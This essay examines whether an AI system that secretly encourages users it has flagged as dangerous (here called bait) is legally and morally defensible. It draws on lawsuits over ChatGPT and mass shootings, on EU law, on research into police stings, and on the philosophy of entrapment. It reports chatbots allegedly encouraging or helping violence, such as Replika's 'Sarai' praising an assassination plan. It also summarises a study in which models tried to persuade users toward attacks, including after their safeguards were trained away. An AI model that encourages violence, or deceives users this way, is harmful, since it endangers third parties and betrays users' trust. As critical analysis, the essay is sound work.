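OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits by September 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The suits over violence allege that ChatGPT encouraged or helped users without anyone at the company planning it. None of the public accounts describes deliberate baiting.

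One group of suits arose from the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, filed her *Complaint* (Joshi, 2026) in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT befriended the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, over several months and told him that three or more deaths usually bring national coverage and that the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30. The shooting began just before noon. Joshi calls ChatGPT defective because it kept Ikner talking and never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. She also argues that section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies.

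PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that OpenAI denied any wrongdoing in "this terrible crime". More suits followed, including one by a survivor against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

In one case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow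 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A second group of lawsuits concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the police, but the company decided against it. She opened a second account. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. In *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, Weichel (2026) reports that the company wants the cases heard in British Columbia rather than California.

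OpenAI also denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026).

The suit whose facts most resemble the running example came in November 2026. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, it alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him.

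Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in September a federal judge sent the consumer-protection case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That month Uthmeier sought an emergency order to halt the company's model development (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Calvert (2026, *Why Regulate Chatbots?*) expects other plaintiffs to use the case as a playbook, whether or not Florida wins.

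A state could bring a consumer-protection claim against a baiting provider too, and the claim might be easier to prove because the provider deceives some of its customers on purpose.

Uthmeier is also promoting a statute that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crime (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Its drafters would need to decide whether pretending to participate counts as participation, the question that divided the courts in *Wilson*.

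### What a deliberate bait would change

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known about the Florida attack would be harder for a baiting provider to make. The provider's classifier had marked the angry user as a possible danger before the assistant replied, and a judge model then recorded his answer as malicious. The provider could respond that such flags are usually wrong, but the less reliable they are, the harder it is to justify baiting people because of them. Under negligence law, even a small chance of serious violence can be enough to require care.

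The user's answer to the bait also tells the provider something it would not otherwise have known. Once the user has described a plan against an identifiable woman, the case looks more like *Tarasoff*. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who realises he has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must also take reasonable care to prevent it, even if he was not careless at first. A provider that asked for the plan would struggle to argue that it had no reason to read the answer.

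Deliberate bait also strengthens the evidence about design. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT was defective because it used follow-up questions to keep a dangerous user engaged, which a baiting system does by design. A safer alternative is easy to identify, because the provider could have refused or asked a neutral question. Wu and colleagues did not test their filter without the bait, so a provider relying on their results could not show that the bait added any protection. The provider would also have fewer refusals to cite in its defence, because it had replaced them with hints of help.

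The provider's intent to bait the user has a limited effect on its liability, because the design documents would prove that it meant to encourage him to reveal a plan, but not that it wanted him to carry it out. This difference also matters for civil aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that platforms that treated terrorists like any other users did not meet that standard. A baiting provider singled out the user, but only pretended to support him. Its knowledge of the danger could still support a finding of recklessness and, in some states, punitive damages.

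### How the provider could defend itself

The provider's simplest defence is that it gave the user nothing he could use. He got the address from a friend, made his own decision and had two days to change his mind. He was also angry before he opened the chat, so the attack might have happened even if the assistant had refused. The argument is strongest if the assistant asked only a single mild question, and weakest if he expressed doubt and the assistant revived the plan.

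The provider could also argue that baiting makes people safer overall. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

The precaution here would be to replace the bait with a neutral question. Suppose that, compared with that question, bait causes three extra attacks among 10,000 users but produces referrals that prevent one, for a net increase of two. If each attack causes $2 million of harm, the expected cost is 2 / 10,000 × $2 million, or $400 per baited user. Replacing the bait would almost certainly cost less than that. If the bait instead prevented more attacks than it caused, the provider would have a good argument that it had acted reasonably.

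These figures are invented, and a real provider would need its own. The provider could count early warning as a benefit only if it acted on what it learned. A system that draws out a user's plan and then only closes the conversation carries the risks of baiting without that benefit.

### The rules in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The ban has applied since February 2025. Under its first paragraph, a system is illegal if

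- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision;
- the person therefore makes a decision that he would not otherwise have made;
- and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him or someone else.

Bait is deceptive, and harm to the former partner counts because the ban covers harm to people other than the user. The middle conditions are harder to meet, because one hint of help probably does not impair a user's judgment enough, though weeks of tailored encouragement might. The ban can apply even if the provider did not want the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neither ban has the exception for detecting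 crime that Article 50 contains.

The EU's product liability directive, 2024/2853, may help the victim more directly. It explicitly treats software as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the provider was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court can presume a defect if the provider refuses, or if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. She could argue that Article 5 of the AI Act is such a requirement.

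Under the directive, another person's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The provider therefore could not have its liability reduced because the user committed the attack, but it could still deny that the bait contributed to it.

Its other main argument would be that she is complaining about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the previous directive in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that this bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The victim would reply that her complaint is about software designed to single out a suspected stalker and encourage him to continue, regardless of the words it used.

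## Whether baiting causes crimes that would not otherwise happen

A provider may deny that its bait contributed to an attack, or may defend baiting by claiming that it makes people safer. Both claims depend on what the same users would have done if the assistant had refused. No published study appears to have measured this. Research on police stings and on chatbots' influence offers indirect evidence, and simple arithmetic shows what a provider would need to find out.

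### When bait does less harm than a refusal

Take a large group of users whose messages a classifier has flagged, and let

- p0 be the chance that a user tries to harm someone after a refusal;
- p1 be the chance that he tries after a bait;
- r be the chance that somebody stops the attempt after a refusal;
- d be the chance that somebody stops it after a bait.

Baiting reduces harm only if

p1(1 − d) < p0(1 − r)

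Baiting reduces harm only if it lowers the chance that a user tries to hurt someone and nobody stops him. Suppose that 1% of users attempt harm after a refusal and 2% after a bait, and that someone stops 10% of the attempts that follow a refusal. Among 10,000 users, refusals would lead to 100 attempts, of which 90 would succeed. Baiting would lead to 200 attempts, so someone would have to stop more than 55% of them (110) for fewer to succeed than after refusals.

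These figures are invented, but the required d depends only on r and on how much the bait multiplies attempts. The next table keeps r at 10%.

| Attempts after bait, compared with a refusal | Share of attempts that someone must stop |
|---|---|
| The same | More than 10% |
| 1.1 times as many | More than 18% |
| 1.5 times as many | More than 40% |
| Twice as many | More than 55% |
| Three times as many | More than 70% |

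In a drug sting d is close to 100%, because the buyer is a police officer and the drugs go into an evidence bag. A provider can usually only make a referral, so stopping the user depends on several steps. Suppose the user reveals his plan 90% of the time, the system notices 90% of those plans, and staff report 80% of the plans it notices. Suppose also that police find the user in time in 60% of the reported cases and stop him in 70% of those. Multiplying the five figures gives a d of about 27%, even though each step succeeds more often than not. At that rate baiting does more harm than good if it increases attempts by more than about 24%.

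Staff judgment alone can break the chain, as it did when OpenAI decided not to alert the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker.

A provider can also refuse a user and then refer him to law enforcement. It still has the angry user's first message on its servers, and Darren Zhou's case reached the FBI without any known baiting. The benefit of baiting is therefore limited to the extra interceptions it makes possible. If the provider doesn't refer users, there may be no extra interceptions, and baiting then helps only if it makes users less likely to attempt harm.

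The formula treats all attempts as equally serious. It also leaves out the harm of deceiving people who were never going to hurt anyone, and the police time spent on false reports.

### People who would never have met a real chance

In economic terms, a sting is useful when it is a cheap way to catch people who are already committing a crime. Punishing someone who would never have offended outside the sting prevents nothing. McAdams (2005), in *The Political Economy of Entrapment*, credits this argument to Richard Posner, Steven Shavell and Bruce Hay, and calls the first group true offenders and the second false offenders.

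McAdams then argues that the division is too simple. Many people would commit a particular crime only if a rare opportunity came along at a bad moment. He calls them probabilistic offenders. Some would take a bribe only if it were enormous, and others would break the law only for someone they loved, or only after losing a job.

Amy Lively might not have sold drugs without a police sting. She was 21, going through a divorce and only weeks past a suicide attempt when she met a police informant at a meeting for recovering addicts and alcoholics. She moved in with him and twice sold cocaine to his "friend", who was a police officer. She had no criminal record, and a court later described the informant as "trolling for targets". Lively said he had asked her every day for two weeks, but he testified that she suggested the sale. Washington's supreme court upheld the jury's rejection of her entrapment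 defence but overturned the conviction because the operation had violated her right to due process.

Hemant Lakhani is a clearer example of someone who was plainly willing to commit a crime but might never have had a real opportunity without the government. He was a 69-year-old businessman who had mostly sold clothing, and he agreed to sell missiles to an undercover agent posing as a terrorist. He spent a year failing to find any. The FBI then arranged for Russian undercover operatives to sell him one, and he was sentenced to 47 years in prison. The federal prosecutor admitted that he did not know whether Lakhani could ever have bought missiles on his own.

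McAdams accepts that punishing such people can have some benefit, since a few of them would eventually have met a real opportunity. But the benefit may be tiny compared with the cost of the sting and the prison sentence. He also shows how easily repeated offers can turn a small risk into a large one. Suppose an official has a 0.1% chance each year of being offered a very large bribe, and a 20% chance of accepting one if it comes. Her yearly chance of taking a bribe is

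0.1% × 20% = 0.02%

If undercover agents offer her the same bribe on five occasions, the chance that she accepts at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Undercover agents could repeatedly offer a woman chances to commit a crime, each no more tempting than one she might meet in ordinary life. They would only be making a rare event common, but they could make her even more likely to commit the crime by approaching her when she is drunk or short of money.

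An assistant is well placed to do both, because the angry user is likely to open the chat on the evenings when he is angriest. It need not be very persuasive on any one evening. But the calculation treats each offer as independent of the earlier ones, and someone who has refused four times may be unlikely to accept a fifth offer.

A sting that tempts a nearly harmless person usually leads to a staged crime and a wasted prosecution, but an AI system that baits the same person may cause a real attack.

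Those extra attacks need not come from the most dangerous users. Suppose that after a refusal, 100 of 10,000 flagged users have a 50% chance of attempting harm, and the other 9,900 have a 0.5% chance. Each group then makes about 50 attempts. If bait has no effect on the dangerous group but raises the others' chance to 1.5%, total attempts roughly double. All the additional attempts come from people who looked almost harmless, and reviewers may find them hard to pick out in advance.

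McAdams thinks police will not weigh these drawbacks properly, because their departments reward arrests. In his example, police can run a sting that makes one arrest a day with an ordinary temptation, or twenty with an extraordinary one. They will choose the second, even if it catches mostly low-risk people. A provider that judges its bait by the number of users who incriminate themselves has a similar incentive. McAdams would have courts ask what sort of people a tactic catches overall, because it is hard to prove what one defendant would otherwise have done. A provider could ask the same question about its bait.

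### Deterrence and displacement

McAdams argues that a sting deters active offenders only if it catches people who were already committing the crime, while some legal scholars argue that punishing anyone who falls for a sting will frighten other offenders. In his example, 100 people commit a certain crime each year and police catch ten of them. A new sting catches six more people. If all six were already committing the crime, an active offender's risk of being caught rises from 10% to 16%. If only three were, it rises to 13%, and if none were, it stays at 10%. He makes an exception for the first sting of its kind, which can warn offenders about a new tactic.

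Baiting can deter only people who know about it, so a provider that keeps it secret deters hardly anyone. If the provider announces it, some dangerous users may stay away, but so may a man with court papers, or someone who wants to talk through violent thoughts before they get worse.

Dangerous users may also move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. The angry user could try another company's assistant or a people-search website. He could also download an open-weight model, which is available to anyone, and run it on his own computer, where no provider would see his messages. If baiting drives him there, the provider may record a success even though the chance of anyone stopping him has fallen.

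### What studies of police stings found

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of a police sting in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1985 and 1986, in which undercover officers bought stolen goods from thieves. Langworthy (1989) tracked the sting's effects over time in *Do Stings Control Crime* and found that it served the police department's own interests but did not achieve its aims for the city, and may have made crime worse. He concluded that police should seriously consider giving up such shopfront stings.

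Fencing stings could backfire because a thief who knows a shop that pays cash has a reason to steal more, and the owners of the goods are real victims. Fencing stings are a better comparison for AI bait than drug stings are, since with both fencing stings and AI bait the encouragement happens in a controlled setting and the harm happens outside it. A study of one city over time found only that a fencing sting may have done harm, and it could not rule out other causes of the change in crime. A guide for police from the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of Community Oriented Policing Services also warns that stings in general sometimes increase crime and, with some exceptions, do not reduce it in the long term.

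Some suspects in terrorism stings may not have been dangerous. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) studied 580 American terrorism prosecutions brought after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They checked the 317 cases that involved an informant for twenty signs of possible entrapment. The signs were widespread, and cases involving a specific plot to attack had significantly more of them than other cases. The researchers estimated that about 9% of all jihadi prosecutions, and 5% of those with informants, had probably stopped a genuine threat.

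The lower figure for informant cases does not prove that informants created the other plots, because the FBI may send informants mainly to people who talk about violence but have no means of carrying it out. Deciding which threats were genuine also takes judgment, and some of the signs rest on defendants' allegations. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, most of these stings caught people who were unlikely to have attacked anyone at the time.

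Aziz (2023) compiled a newer database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021. Aziz objects that prosecutors use offensive social media posts from before the sting as evidence that the defendant was predisposed to terrorism, even when an informant or undercover agent developed and led the plot. A provider could make the same mistake with an angry user's earlier messages. If it treats angry talk as a sign that he would have acted without the bait, it will overestimate p0 and underestimate the risk of baiting.

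The best evidence in favour of stings comes from cases in which officers pose as children online. In *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders*, Mitchell, Wolak and Finkelhor (2005) surveyed 2,574 American law-enforcement agencies and interviewed investigators about arrests made in the year beginning July 2000. They compared 124 people arrested only through such stings with 129 who had met real victims online.

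| | Arrested only through a sting | Arrested with a real victim |
|---|---|---|
| Possessed child pornography | 41% | 39% |
| Earlier arrest for a sexual offence against a minor | 4% | 11% |
| Earlier arrest for a non-sexual offence | 13% | 26% |
| Known violent behaviour | 3% | 18% |

The people caught by stings had less serious records, but they were just as likely to possess child pornography. Of the 143 people arrested in the stings, 19 (13%) turned out to have committed crimes against real children they had met online. The researchers put those 19 in the second column, so the first column somewhat understates how dangerous the people caught by stings were.

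The officers' methods may also have affected whom they caught. About half of the stings began in sexually oriented chat rooms, compared with 15% of the cases with real victims, and the stings moved faster. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the officers may have caught naive offenders who lacked the skills to win a real teenager's trust. They also note that police were probably quicker than real teenagers to respond to sexual advances and would rarely say no, a fault shared by an AI assistant that never objects.

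Mitchell and colleagues interviewed prosecutors about 34 undercover cases, of which 91% ended in guilty pleas and none in a successful entrapment defence. They take the high conviction rate as a sign that the arrests were sound. But a conviction shows that the person broke the law in the sting, not that he would have done so without it. Mitchell, Finkelhor and colleagues (2010) estimate that arrests from online undercover operations rose from 826 in 2000 to 3,137 in 2006, but this growth is better evidence of police effort than of crime prevented.

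Research on stash-house stings examines whom the police target. In these stings, like the one that caught Leslie Mayfield, agents invite people to rob a drug house that does not exist. Columbia Law School's *Report by Professor Jeff Fagan Finds Discrimination in Chicago Drug Stings* describes an analysis of 94 people arrested near Chicago since 2006, of whom 91% were Black or Hispanic. Fagan estimated a 0.1% chance of selecting that many Black or Hispanic people at random and concluded that the federal agency responsible was discriminating by race.

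In *United States v. Brown* (2018), Rubén Castillo, the chief federal judge in Chicago, also criticised these stings, although he refused to dismiss the charges. He noted that many potential defendants had only minor criminal records and that the invented story could greatly increase their sentences, presumably because agents chose the amount of drugs in the imaginary house. If police choose the target and the size of the crime, a long sentence is weak evidence that the defendant was dangerous. But even if the selection was unfair, the people selected might have committed crimes without the sting.

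None of these studies can measure p0, because none followed similar people whom the police left alone. Mitchell and colleagues compared arrested people with other arrested people. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk used case records to judge what suspects might have done, and Langworthy could only compare a city with itself at other times.

A provider could in principle get better evidence on whether baiting causes crimes by randomly giving some flagged users a refusal and others a bait. If the true rates of attempted harm were 1% and 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 in each. The provider would also have to find out what the users did after they left the chat. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that encouraged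 suspected stalkers and then counted how many attacked someone. A trial comparing a refusal with a neutral question would be easier to defend.

### Whether a chatbot's encouragement changes what people do

Experiments on AI influence can have proper comparison groups because they involve less serious wrongdoing. Some measure what participants do, while others measure only what participants say they would do.

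In a 2024 study in *The Economic Journal*, Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. Some first read advice encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by a language model. Advice encouraging dishonesty made people lie more whether a person or a model had written it, and even when they knew it came from an AI. Advice encouraging honesty had no detectable benefit. If the same were true of bait, a few messages encouraging a crime could do harm that later warnings would not undo.

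In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis and other colleagues let people delegate reporting die rolls to a machine. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than a fifth were when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they do not have to spell out the dishonest act. Bait that hints the assistant will help might similarly let the angry user feel that the assistant is doing the wrongful part for him, though the experiments did not test that.

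Both studies recorded real choices with real money at stake. But lying about a die roll does little harm, and a person who will do that may still be very unlikely to wait outside a woman's door.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, is closer to the angry user's situation. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues had some participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and trusted it more. A bait model that tells the angry user his former partner owes him an explanation may therefore strengthen his view and make him more likely to come back.

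However, the study measured intentions, which often don't lead to actions. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Being less willing to apologise is also very different from being willing to attack someone.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models will try to persuade people toward harm. Each model was told to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, ranging from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom. A separate model judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion.

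Many models complied. GPT-4o mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade users in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to remove its safeguards. All of these models are well behind current ones, and Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 much less likely to comply after the researchers contacted the company.

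The results don't measure how many people such arguments would persuade, since no people took part. But they suggest that a provider could not rely on the model itself to keep bait mild. The model may produce a great deal of encouragement if its instructions call for it or if retraining weakens its safeguards.

### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

*R v Chail* (2023) is an early criminal case in which a chatbot encouraged someone who then acted on his plan. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and it called his stated purpose of assassinating the Queen "very wise".

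Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, with a further five on extended licence. Hilliard described the exchanges with Sarai and accepted that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had made him especially vulnerable to encouragement. But he found that Chail's homicidal thoughts began before his psychosis. Earlier in 2021, before he began talking to Sarai, Chail had applied for military and police jobs, hoping to get close to the royal family.

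The court had to decide how much Chail was to blame, not whether he would have stayed at home if the chatbot, Sarai, had objected. His applications suggest that he might have gone anyway, but the messages suggest that Sarai strengthened his resolve. The lawsuits over later chatbot-related violence also leave it unclear whether the violence would have happened without the chatbots. Sarai's encouragement also seems to have been accidental.

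### Where bait could prevent harm

Bait could sometimes lower the chance of an attack, because it keeps an angry man occupied for the evening and he may be calmer by morning. The table at the start of this section assumes that bait never reduces attempts, but if bait cut them by more than 10%, it would do better than a refusal even without any interceptions. The experiments on sycophancy give some reason to doubt that bait has this calming effect, because a conversation that agrees with his grievance may prolong it. A calmer conversation might occupy him for just as long without that risk.

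Wasting an attacker's time makes more sense when the attacker needs the assistant's help. Someone who cannot write malware without an AI system makes no progress while HoneyTrap gives him nonsense answers. The benefit shrinks if he has other models to try or uses software to send his messages, since a program can run several conversations at once.

Earlier detection is a larger benefit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that undercover officers can sometimes intervene before anyone has abused a child, and the 13% with real victims show that a sting can also uncover crimes already under way. Bait could do the same if a user responded by describing something he had already done, such as following his former partner home. The provider would then have something police could check, and d might be much higher than for a vague threat.

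Bait could also make offenders distrust one another. McAdams notes that if people knew unusually good criminal opportunities never came from the police, they could safely accept them. Because stings are possible, they have reason to suspect every such offer. This matters most in illegal markets, where buyers and sellers have to trust strangers. A Telegram seller who thinks half his customers are bots like LURE will spend time checking them and may turn real buyers away.

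The angry user can get an address from a mutual friend, without relying on strangers or technical help. After that he needs only the resolve to go, which is what encouragement is most likely to give him.

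## Whether an assistant should bait, and what it can do instead

Suppose the bait does no visible harm. The angry user describes a plan, the assistant ends the chat, and he never looks for his former partner. Nobody prosecutes him, and he would not appear in any study of crime. Even so, philosophers who write about entrapment disagree about whether someone has wronged him.

### Encouraging what the rules forbid

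The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that police who invite a crime undermine the law they are supposed to enforce. In *The serpent beguiled me and I did eat* (1985), he compared the law to the command "Do not do this," whereas an officer who suggests a crime is in effect saying "Do this." Dworkin called that unfair to the citizen and "conceptually incoherent".

The incoherence is hard to state exactly. An officer who asks for drugs doesn't claim that selling them is legal, so he doesn't contradict the law. *What is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, an article by Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, proposes a more precise version of the objection, in which the officer pursues contrary ends by trying both to prevent crime and to bring one about. But an officer might sensibly bring about one crime to prevent ten. The article concludes that the objection covers every case of police entrapment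 only if officers have an absolute duty not to create crimes.

The article also argues that someone creates a crime only by using words or gestures to influence another person's will. Being necessary for the crime to happen is not enough, since that is also true of the criminal's parents. On this view, an assistant that accidentally revealed the former partner's address would make stalking easier without creating it. An assistant that persuaded the user to confront her would create the crime even if it gave him no practical help.

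A similar objection applies to a provider's terms of use, although they are not law. If the terms forbid harassment and the assistant tells an angry user that his former partner owes him an explanation, the provider is encouraging what it forbids. The provider could answer that it wants an admission, not a crime, and that it can consistently want both to stop stalkers and to identify them. That answer is good if the assistant only asks about the user's plans. It is weaker if staff judge the bait by how many users describe a plan, because they then have a reason to prefer that a user form a plan rather than drop the idea.

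### Taking the wrongdoer's side

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi argue that entrapment is harder to justify than tempting someone or testing their virtue. In their article on virtue testing, they reject two familiar explanations for this, including the philosopher Paul Hughes's view that entrapment tempts people and that temptation compromises their autonomy. They reply that people can resist many temptations, and that someone can be entrapped without feeling tempted.

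The other explanation is that it is always wrong to intend that anybody do wrong. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi test it with a variation on a real attack. In May 1842 John Francis aimed a pistol at Queen Victoria, a day after an earlier attempt had failed. In their version, Prince Albert sees Francis loading the gun and keeps quiet until Francis raises it, so that guards can catch him in the act. Albert intends Francis to do something wrong, yet they think Albert acts permissibly.

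Their own explanation is that a person who recommends or requests a wrongful act becomes morally allied with it. They compare this with the view that lying is worse than other deception because a liar commits himself to the falsehood. Someone who discovers he was entrapped can fairly protest, "But you told me to do it!" Francis could not have made that complaint against Albert.

The angry user could not make that complaint about a neutral question. The complaint would be weak if made about the hint that people can be traced, and strong if the assistant had said his former partner owed him an explanation. He might add that he had asked the assistant for help and took its answer as advice.

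The alliance does not depend on wanting the crime to happen. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi imagine a junior officer who disapproves of entrapment but has orders to ask suspected dealers for drugs, so he asks only those who seem likely to refuse. They think his requests still need more justification than temptation would, because he is asking for something he thinks nobody should ask for. A provider that encourages a user to commit a crime while hoping he won't is in a similar position. Its lack of criminal intent may protect it in court, but on this account it has still sided with wrongdoing.

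They also say that entrapment, temptation or a virtue test is worse when the person behind it believes the target is not disposed to do wrong later, and when that person does not intend the operation to prevent later wrongdoing. If a provider knows most flagged users are harmless, the first condition applies to nearly everyone it baits. The second applies if the provider merely closes the chat after an admission.

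High enough stakes can outweigh both. In their example, a police chief believes his officers are honest but must prove it to prevent serious unrest, so he leaves money lying around the station to test them. They think the test is justified, and they would not rule out entrapment if the threatened unrest were bad enough. A provider that only wants a better-performing filter has no comparable excuse.

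### The wrong to the person baited

These arguments concern the conduct of whoever sets the trap, while Jeffrey Howard's concerns the person who falls into it. Stanhope (2019), in *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment*, explains Howard's argument with an example in which Barry encourages the impressionable Carl to kidnap and torture Leila. Everyone agrees that Barry wrongs Leila, but Howard thinks Barry also wrongs Carl.

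Howard's reason is that people have a capacity to work out what is right and act on it, and others must respect that capacity. He thinks respecting it includes helping people use it successfully. It follows that nobody may foreseeably make another person more likely to do wrong, except by doing something they have a right to do anyway, such as walking through a neighbourhood where bigots might attack them. Tempting people, inciting them and teaching them false beliefs about morality all break this rule.

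If Howard is right, the angry user has a complaint even if he never leaves the house, because a bait that treats his search as reasonable makes it harder for him to see why he should leave her alone. He has that complaint whether a company or a detective wrote the bait, and whether or not anyone later punishes him. The argument therefore also covers people tempted by a private party, who have no entrapment defence in American law.

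Stanhope accepts the duty to respect people's moral capacity but denies that it always rules out police entrapment. People exercise their agency even when they reason badly. Liberals who oppose paternalism likewise value people's personal choices, even foolish ones. Respect may therefore require only the basic conditions for moral reasoning, such as a decent education, enough sleep, and freedom from indoctrination and excessive pain. Stanhope is inclined to think that police entrapment is sometimes permissible and even obligatory.

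This is a serious objection to a general ban on encouraging wrongdoing. It is a weaker defense of baiting a man who is exhausted and distraught, because he may not meet some of the conditions on Stanhope's list. An assistant that kept him talking about his grievance until four in the morning would make him even less likely to meet them.

### A free choice and a hidden purpose

A defender of baiting can reply that nobody forced the user to write that he would wait outside her door, and that a competent adult is responsible for what he decides after hearing bad advice. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi largely agree. They argue that a target remains culpable to the extent that his autonomy is intact, citing Altman and Lee's *Legal entrapment* (1983).

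But the user can be responsible for his choice and still have a complaint about how the provider got him to make it. In Haeg's *Entrapment and Manipulation*, an undercover officer at a university party poses as a drug dealer and presses a guest to deliver drugs to a house down the street. The guest refuses, then gives in, and police arrest him when he arrives. Haeg thinks the guest is as culpable as if a real dealer had persuaded him. The officer still wrongs him by manipulating him with a hidden intention, and the state completes that manipulation when it punishes him.

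Haeg also applies the idea outside criminal law. In one example, a boss wants to dismiss an employee without severance pay, so he gets a colleague to talk her into breaking a company rule and watches on a security camera. She broke the rule, but the boss has at least some moral reason not to dismiss her for it. A provider that baits a user into breaking its terms and then closes the user's account is doing much the same thing, even if the police are never involved.

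Handing the case to someone else does not remove the problem. In another of Haeg's examples, one country entraps a citizen of a second country. The second country knows nothing of the trap and has agreed by treaty to punish him. Haeg thinks it still has a reason not to. By the same reasoning, a court that had no part in a company's bait would have a moral reason to care about it, even where the law requires the court to disregard it.

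The purpose of the bait affects how bad it is. Haeg thinks it is much less wrong to induce someone to carry drugs if police only want to find the supplier and don't plan to punish the carrier. By that standard, HoneyTrap, which uses decoy answers to waste an attacker's time, is less objectionable than a system that collects admissions for the police. Haeg also makes an exception for some people whom undercover agents have radicalised. Police may sometimes punish such a person if he would otherwise be a serious danger to the public, because leaving him free would be worse than the wrong done to him.

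### Can a wrongdoer lose the right to honesty?

Christopher Nathan's *The Ethics of Undercover Policing* (2022) gives the best moral defence of deceiving suspects, by comparing it with self-defence. An attacker who threatens an innocent person loses his right not to be harmed, to the extent needed to stop him. Nathan argues that someone responsible for a criminal threat can likewise make himself liable to deception and manipulation.

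*Review of “The Ethics of Undercover Policing”* illustrates the view with Derek, the head of a ruthless gang, and Paul, an undercover officer who becomes his trusted adviser. Derek has no complaint about Paul's lies. But Paul may also have to deceive Derek's mother, who thinks her son runs an honest business. She has done nothing to lose her rights, so Paul can justify deceiving her only as the lesser evil. He is permitted to do much less to her than to Derek, and she may deserve reparation.

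A man who has decided to ambush his former partner is like Derek. If a false hint of help makes it easier to stop him, he can hardly object that the assistant was dishonest. But his first message does not show that he has decided on an ambush. If he forms the plan because the assistant encouraged him, the provider cannot use the plan to justify the encouragement. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Jacobson* when it required evidence of readiness from before the government's first letter.

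A process server who asks for the same address is more like Derek's mother. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, more than 99% of the people baited were not malicious. Nathan's argument about liability would apply to fewer than 1% of the baits, and the provider would have to defend the rest as lesser evils. The provider would also owe something to the people it had misled, but it could not easily compensate them without revealing the bait.

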